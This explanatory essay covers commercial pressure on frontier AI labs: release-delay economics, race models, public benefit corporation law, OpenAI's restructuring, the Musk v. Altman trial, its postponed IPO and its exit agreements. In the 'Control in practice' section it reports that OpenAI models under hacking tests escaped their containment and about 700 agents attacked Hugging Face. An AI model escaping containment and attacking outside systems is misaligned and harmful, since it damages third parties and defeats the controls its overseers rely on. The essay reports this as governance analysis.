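# Commercial incentives at frontier AI companies, and how openly the companies speak about them

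## How commercial pressure bears on safety decisions

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They earn money from the models they release, and they also decide how long to test a model before release, which dangers to test for, and what result would be bad enough to hold it back. These two roles conflict whenever more caution would cost money.

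A commercial incentive is a gain or loss in revenue, investment, market share or share price that depends on a decision. Some of these incentives favour safety. Customers avoid a product that leaks their data or deletes their files. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that labs have some profit motive to build safe AI where the market demands it or where they fear costly regulation. That motive is much weaker for harms to people who are not customers, or harms that appear long after the sale.

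### What a frontier lab sells, and what it spends

Frontier AI companies mainly sell access to their models, as Anthropic does with Claude. The largest of Anthropic's three sales channels by revenue serves developers and businesses that pay for each token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) with no minimum commitment, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile by the investor Inter Capital. These customers can easily switch to a rival's better model, so a lab's income depends heavily on how its newest model compares with its rivals' models.

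Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so even safety research that delays no release occupies chips the lab could have used to earn revenue or train the next model.

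Labs have to pay for much of this before a new model brings in any income, so they depend on outside capital. Anthropic's filings from late 2026 show that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and it attributed the quarter's operating loss mainly to expensive short-term compute. It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total.

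At the third-quarter rate, $895 billion is about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can meet such commitments only if it keeps growing or raising money. The pressure comes from these future bills, since the company was not short of cash. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised.

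### Investors, suppliers and staff

Investors fund a lab because they expect its value to rise, and a lab that will need more money later has to maintain that expectation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments under this kind of pressure. In their account, a bidder who plans to run a company less scrupulously can offer its shareholders more for it. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Boards anticipate such bids and drop the costly commitments themselves.

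*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, extends the idea to AI companies that had not yet sold shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their governance to limit the influence of ordinary shareholders. But they also gave large stakes in future profits to those they most needed to keep, namely scarce researchers and the technology companies that supply their compute. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that they push for profit as hard as any shareholder would.

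The main evidence comes from OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's large investor and compute supplier, and the board reversed its decision (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, 2026). The episode shows that staff and a supplier together could overrule the board. It is weaker evidence of their motives, since employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's conduct, as well as concern for their shares.

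### What a two-month delay costs

A small calculation shows how these pressures reach a single release decision. It is illustrative: only the quarterly revenue is a real figure.

Suppose a company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter and a finished model that would add 20 percent, or $3.4 billion a quarter. Its safety staff want two more months of testing. Two months is two thirds of a quarter, so the delay would cost about $2.3 billion in revenue.

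Suppose too that the testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by one percentage point. The delay would then reduce expected harm by $10 billion. That is well above the $2.3 billion the delay would cost the company, so the company ought to wait, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting for a better model. But the company would not bear all of the harm. If lawsuits, fines and lost business would leave it with a tenth of the damage, waiting would save it only $1 billion, so it would release the model. On these numbers, the company would wait only if it expected to bear more than about 23 percent of the harm.

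The result depends on how much of the extra revenue is profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15 percent. If the new model earned no more than that, two months' delay would cost about $340 million in profit, and even a company bearing only a tenth of the harm would wait. That company would release the model without waiting if it kept more than about 44 cents of each extra dollar. Large long-term chip commitments make waiting more expensive, because a lab has to pay for the chips whether or not it releases the model, so a dollar of lost revenue may cost it most of a dollar in profit.

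The one percentage point is the least certain number. Nobody can measure it precisely, and the people who estimate it work for a company that earns more if the estimate is low. This is a conflict of interest, which means that the person or body making a judgement gains from a particular answer. Even if nobody lies, a team that believes the risk is between a tenth of a point and three points can settle on the lower end without noticing why.

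Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. It also rated competition between developers as one of the two most severe of 24 risks. Relying on judgment rather than observed frequencies, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from this competition at 16.6 percent within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards.

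### What a rival changes

Suppose that, in the same example, a competitor launches during the two months and takes customers worth 5 percent of the company's revenue for a year. The company loses another $3.4 billion, which brings the cost of waiting to $5.7 billion. If the competitor's model is also about as dangerous, and half of the risk the company avoids by waiting therefore remains, the delay saves $5 billion in expected harm instead of $10 billion. That is less than the cost of waiting, so even a company that had to pay for all of the damage would release its model without the delay.

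*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the general form of this problem. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity", measures how much the team minds losing.

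Consider a team that does not know how capable anyone is, itself included, and is thinking of cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against this, the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting where gain and loss are equal:

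*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

When *µ* and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams choose one fifth and the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This last result concerns openness about how capable a company's models are, not openness about what the company stands to gain.

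In one respect the model is more alarming than the worked example, because its teams cut safety even though they share fully in any disaster. In other respects it represents the industry poorly. It has one race with one winner, while labs release successive AI models and divide the market. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for a real company.

Gan models the two mechanisms together: each lab bears only part of the danger it adds, and each wants to arrive first. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months. The contest to be first explains 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two orders in which the mechanisms can be removed. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would therefore solve only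 part of the problem. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. But these numbers rest on strong assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice brought faster progress and a growing private risk. It varied how severe that risk was, and found that falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe option. The finding fits the model, although the participants did not have boards and lawyers as executives do. It suggests watching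 companies most closely just after a rival has overtaken them.

### Two views of profit at the frontier

People who worry about AI disagree over what a careful company should do in such a race. One view, which Anthropic represents more than any other lab, is that a safety-minded company must succeed commercially to have influence. On this view, only a company with frontier models can study their dangers directly, attract the best researchers, set practices for others to copy and speak to governments with authority. If it held back, a less careful company would take its customers and its place. Mowshowitz sees this view in Anthropic's filing, which he reads to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

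In both race models, restraint by one company achieves little, which supports part of this argument. But an additional competitor generally makes the race more dangerous, so a safety-minded company that joins has to improve the others' conduct enough to make up for any danger it adds.

The opposing view is that only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier, whatever their structure. Only large investors and technology companies can provide the money needed to stay there, and they will not fund a lab that might shelve a finished model for the public good. A lab that wants to put safety first must therefore behave like competitors that do not, or lose its compute and staff to them. On this view, unusual boards and voluntary safety policies last only until they become expensive, so outsiders should treat the labs as ordinary companies and rely on legislation instead.

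Governance structures can still matter. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, at enormous risk to investors. Fried and Reiter worry that boards that guard a company's mission may do too much, and may harm both investors and the mission. They think OpenAI may have ended up less safe after the failed dismissal, because several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. But the board was defeated quickly, as the sceptics would have predicted.

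Most of what labs do fits both views, since both predict that a lab will raise money, grow and release strong models. Their predictions differ only when caution would lose a company money that it could afford to lose. A company of the kind the first view describes would sometimes accept the loss, while a pure profit-maximiser would accept it only if it expected to get the money back, for example through a better reputation. Declarations of good intent do not show which kind of company is making them, because either kind can make them without losing money.

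### What the law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both become public benefit corporations, a for-profit legal form meant to give caution some legal weight. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this also serves the shareholders financially. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also has a trust with no financial stake in the company that can elect most of the board.

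The public benefit corporation form gives directors real freedom. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided the first case on what directors of these companies owe shareholders when control changes hands. MPower Financing, a student lender, had accepted a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 to about 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the suit, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put the best price first, as the law firm Cooley explained in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). The statute protects a director's decision about how to balance competing interests if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if the decision was not one that every sensible person would reject.

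In the worked example, the board of a public benefit corporation could lawfully give up $2.3 billion to test for two more months. Because the law does not require any particular amount of caution, the board could also lawfully release the model at once, provided it had informed itself about the danger and weighed it.

The people at risk also cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A fairly small investor could therefore sue a listed lab, but would still have to overcome the legal protection for informed directors. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two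 years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The statute also defines conflict of interest more narrowly than people ordinarily do. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A director who would profit personally from an early release can therefore count as legally disinterested when the board decides whether to allow it.

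### Four questions for each case

A company's legal form and stated mission don't show how it will choose when safety and commercial interests conflict, so the evidence has to come from particular decisions. The same four questions apply to each decision, at any company.

1. What did the company stand to gain or lose? The answer may be revenue, but it may also be an investment round, a lead over a rival or the value of employees' shares.
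2. What did it say about that interest, and when? Candour means telling the people affected, unprompted and in time to matter, about an interest and its effect on a decision. An admission that follows a leak or a lawsuit does not meet this standard, and neither does a general remark that competition is intense.
3. What did it decide? A company can describe its incentives accurately and still follow them, or say nothing and accept a loss for the sake of safety.
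4. Who outside the company could check? Outsiders can see a release date or a missing document for themselves. They usually cannot see how much testing a team asked for, or who refused it, unless the company, an employee or a court lets them.

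## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company preparing to sell shares

OpenAI began as an attempt to do AI research without commercial incentives. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to pay. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It argued that having no financial obligations would help its researchers focus on doing good.

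The founders were conceding that the need to make money can distort a lab's judgement. Their plan also depended on research staying cheap. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

### A company with capped profits

By March 2019 OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than planned. The most impressive AI systems used the most compute, and the lab expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said openly that it wanted to raise more capital and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it do so while serving its mission.

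Investors in the new arm could earn returns up to a fixed cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

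A cap like this does little to weaken commercial incentives. Until the return reaches the limit, an investor gains from each extra dollar of profit, as in any other company. The 100-fold cap mainly determined who would receive the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable.

OpenAI also had rules for conflicts of interest on its nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit arm, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed papers that opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. This meets the standard of candour well, because OpenAI voluntarily told the people affected about the conflict before they invested or took the job.

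In 2019 OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, not commercial products. It hoped to decide how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work. But a year later it was charging for access to its GPT-3 model.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, four months after the for-profit arm opened. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding promise. Microsoft's total investment later passed $13 billion, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026). The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's mission statements year by year and found that the 2021 version still included the phrase about financial return. The phrase may have been accurate for the nonprofit, but most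 of the staff had worked for the for-profit arm since 2019.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and employees. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, lost their seats.

The board had every legal power it needed, because under the 2019 structure the nonprofit controlled the company, and neither employees nor investors had a vote on who ran it. But OpenAI's value lay in its researchers and its compute, and the board had no power to keep either. Nearly all of the staff had threatened to join Microsoft. Microsoft also held rights to OpenAI's technology short of AGI (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025), so it could have continued much of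 the work itself. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

The conflict-of-interest rule did not help here because it only kept directors with a financial stake from voting on certain decisions. Employees and investors with a stake could still leave.

Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed. The outcome supports this conclusion, although the employees' motives may have been mixed. The board had also given the public very few details. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a complaint they could not examine. Before it acts, a board in this position needs evidence it can show to staff, and probably an agreement with its main supplier.

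Outsiders also could not judge the board's accusation that the chief executive had lacked candour, because the board had not published its evidence and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged departing employees from criticising the company.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

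To restructure, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit is based, not to object. They supervise charities on behalf of the people the charities are meant to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control "after engagement and prompting" by the two officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations opposing the restructuring had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

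The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The table follows the comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the for-profit arm | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety |
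| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

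The Foundation's warrant entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution might be better for the public. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive. They were worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so a safety decision that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper. The Foundation is meant to guard the mission, but it therefore has a conflict of interest too, although its gains go to charity rather than to its directors.

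### Formal control

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, called Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms.

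Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carried one vote, the other investors' 74 percent would be enough to remove a director without the Foundation, provided about nine tenths of them agreed. They could not choose the replacement, but they could repeatedly remove directors they thought too cautious.

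The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive its information.

The two attorneys general also secured a rule that goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh $2.3 billion in lost revenue against two more months of testing, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost revenue.

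The California agreement contains several further conditions:

- The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.
- Within a year of the recapitalisation, a second director besides Kolter must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's own board decides who counts as independent.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights.
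- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

These terms partly make up for the weak enforcement of public benefit law, because the attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf if OpenAI breaks the agreement or if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission.

The agreement also has gaps. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions it treats as matters of safety and security. The rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. OpenAI might also ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if its terms made a share offering difficult, according to Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor whose work with Reiter compares OpenAI's structure with Anthropic's (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission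 Wall Street can veto*).

### Control in practice

Many critics of the restructuring doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. People who spoke to CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described several ways the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

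The best evidence against Weissman's view came later, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had held up others by requesting more information. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance, counts this in the company's favour. Kolter was under oath, and a delay costs money, so his testimony carries more weight than a statement of good intentions. Its main weakness is that it gives little detail about which models the committee delayed, for how long and at what cost.

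Apart from Kolter, the two boards had the same members at the time of the September review. A director who thinks the company is putting profit first would therefore have to oppose, on the Foundation's board, a decision that he or she may have helped make on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two more shared directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both are chief executives of banking companies that OpenAI's website presents as customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible listing.

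The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Asked about safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that most of the expertise is in the company the committee oversees, though it doesn't show that he had forgotten the committee.

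An incident in summer 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee learns. During tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. There is no public evidence that money influenced these decisions. The incident mainly shows that serious problems can occur during development, before the committee has a finished model to hold back.

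On September 9 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by its verifiable conduct. His appointment fulfils the condition for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, provided he does not also join the company's board.

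### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left the board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping. He asked the court to award $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board and reverse the for-profit structure.

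OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had known this. It said he sued because he had failed to gain control of the company and wanted to help xAI, the competitor he founded in 2023. Both sides therefore had commercial reasons to present the history as they did.

The charitable trust claim depended largely on messages between Musk, Altman and Brockman from around OpenAI's founding. The court had to decide whether those messages created a formal trust and whether the later restructuring broke it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

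Much of the testimony was about money and honesty. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. A 10 percent change in the company's value would gain or cost him about $3 billion. People affected by his decisions would want to know about that interest, though it doesn't prove that money guides them. Toner and McCauley testified about Altman's 2023 dismissal, and former directors said he had misled them. Altman testified that he and the other founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk had sought more control and then abandoned them.

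On May 18 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, so his 2024 suit could not succeed if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before a date in 2021. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal.

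OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not clear it of the claims that it broke a promise or that anyone enriched himself unjustly, because the court never decided them. Murray and Andhov add that the outcome shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk had the money for years of litigation, but he lost because he sued too late.

The trial gave outsiders information they could not otherwise have checked. Some of it helped OpenAI, notably Kolter's account of the delays. If OpenAI wanted people to trust the committee, it had good reason to publicise that account earlier. Its failure to do so suggests that ordinary corporate secrecy, as well as any wish to hide bad news, keeps such facts from the public.

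### The postponed share offering

Three weeks after the verdict, on June 8, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the regulator review the draft before investors see it. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had not chosen a date, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Anthropic had made a confidential filing a week earlier.

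OpenAI's expected date then moved several times:

- On June 10 PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman had given employees that timetable.
- In late June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration was the performance of SpaceX, whose shares had risen after its listing and then fallen quickly. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, gave another reason: Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, when the company's latest was $852 billion.
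- In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

Altman said in an interview published on September 12 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate, including on a possible joint slowdown. It also needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

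The argument behind this is reasonable. Public shareholders can sell at any time, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff. A company that expects to pause a training run or hold back a model has good reason to avoid that pressure. The safety concerns were also real. The Hugging Face attack had become public about eight weeks earlier, and an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI had just resigned, accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly.

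But safety cannot be the whole explanation, because reports of a delay to 2027 had described financial motives eleven weeks before Altman gave this reason. At most, safety turned a likely delay into a definite one. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, observed that the statement also put pressure on OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which was preparing its own offering and whose chief executive had just called for slower AI development.

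The delay would be a sacrifice only if it cost OpenAI something. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) reported that investors had already put more than $180 billion into the company, and wondered whether Altman found it easier to discuss fears about the future than present concerns. By early November, OpenAI was in talks to raise about $30 billion more privately at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, partly as protection in case the listing slipped past 2027, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. On those terms, waiting made capital cheaper, because OpenAI would sell about 2.1 percent of the company to raise $30 billion, compared with about 3.5 percent at June's valuation.

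Employees and early investors have to wait longer to sell their shares on a public market, and OpenAI let Anthropic reach that market first. These sacrifices are real but much smaller than holding back a finished model would be, and delaying a share sale does not itself make any model safer. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks before the interview.

The financial reasons for waiting grew stronger in the autumn. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's forecast for the quarter. It was on course to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, against a plan of $25 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, collected these figures from several news reports. Flat revenue is an ordinary reason to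 put off a listing, but the cash shortfall is a reason to hurry, because at that rate $30 billion would last only eight months.

In early December Brockman told employees to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business", and said the company's main target was a measure of revenue. In September Altman had presented distance from shareholders as an advantage. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI plans to settle its safety questions before it lists its shares, but Altman had named no safety condition for listing.

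The plan has not changed since September. On December 8 Brockman again said that OpenAI would most likely go public in 2027, and that it would do so when it decided the time was right. Until then its prospectus remains confidential, so the public cannot read an account of the company's commercial risks that it wrote under legal liability.

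## What departing employees could say, and what it cost them

Employees of a frontier lab can often see how much testing a safety team asked for and who refused it. But labs pay their staff partly in shares, so employees who criticise the company may lower the value of their own pay. OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

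In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, made OpenAI's exit terms public. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and they could not acknowledge that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

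Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to earn it, so taking it back is much like reclaiming past wages. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that the threat to do so was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported.

New employees learned from their contracts only that they would have to sign a "general release" on leaving or forfeit their equity. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. Employees had 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes a further clause that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

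Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision threatening equity had been in place since 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit arm. A former employee from 2017 commented under the post that the exit agreement at that time had no such threat, because OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and its staff had no equity.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated April 10, 2023, that gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity, and Kwon had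 signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose the equity.

Altman may have signed the papers without reading the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But he was responsible for what he signed, and the papers show that he could have known about the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit. Markov worked at OpenAI when Altman gave his explanation, but by the time of the declaration he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

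Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before his message. OpenAI told former employees about the correction only after Vox published the story, so its admission was not candid. The company was much less open about this term, which protected its reputation, than it had been in 2019, when it warned investors and staff that its mission came first.

After the reports, OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity and released former employees from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. In some emails to former employees, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, while in others it lifted only the bans on criticism and on recruiting its staff. One former employee, still bound to keep the agreement secret, had to ask permission before mentioning the release in public.

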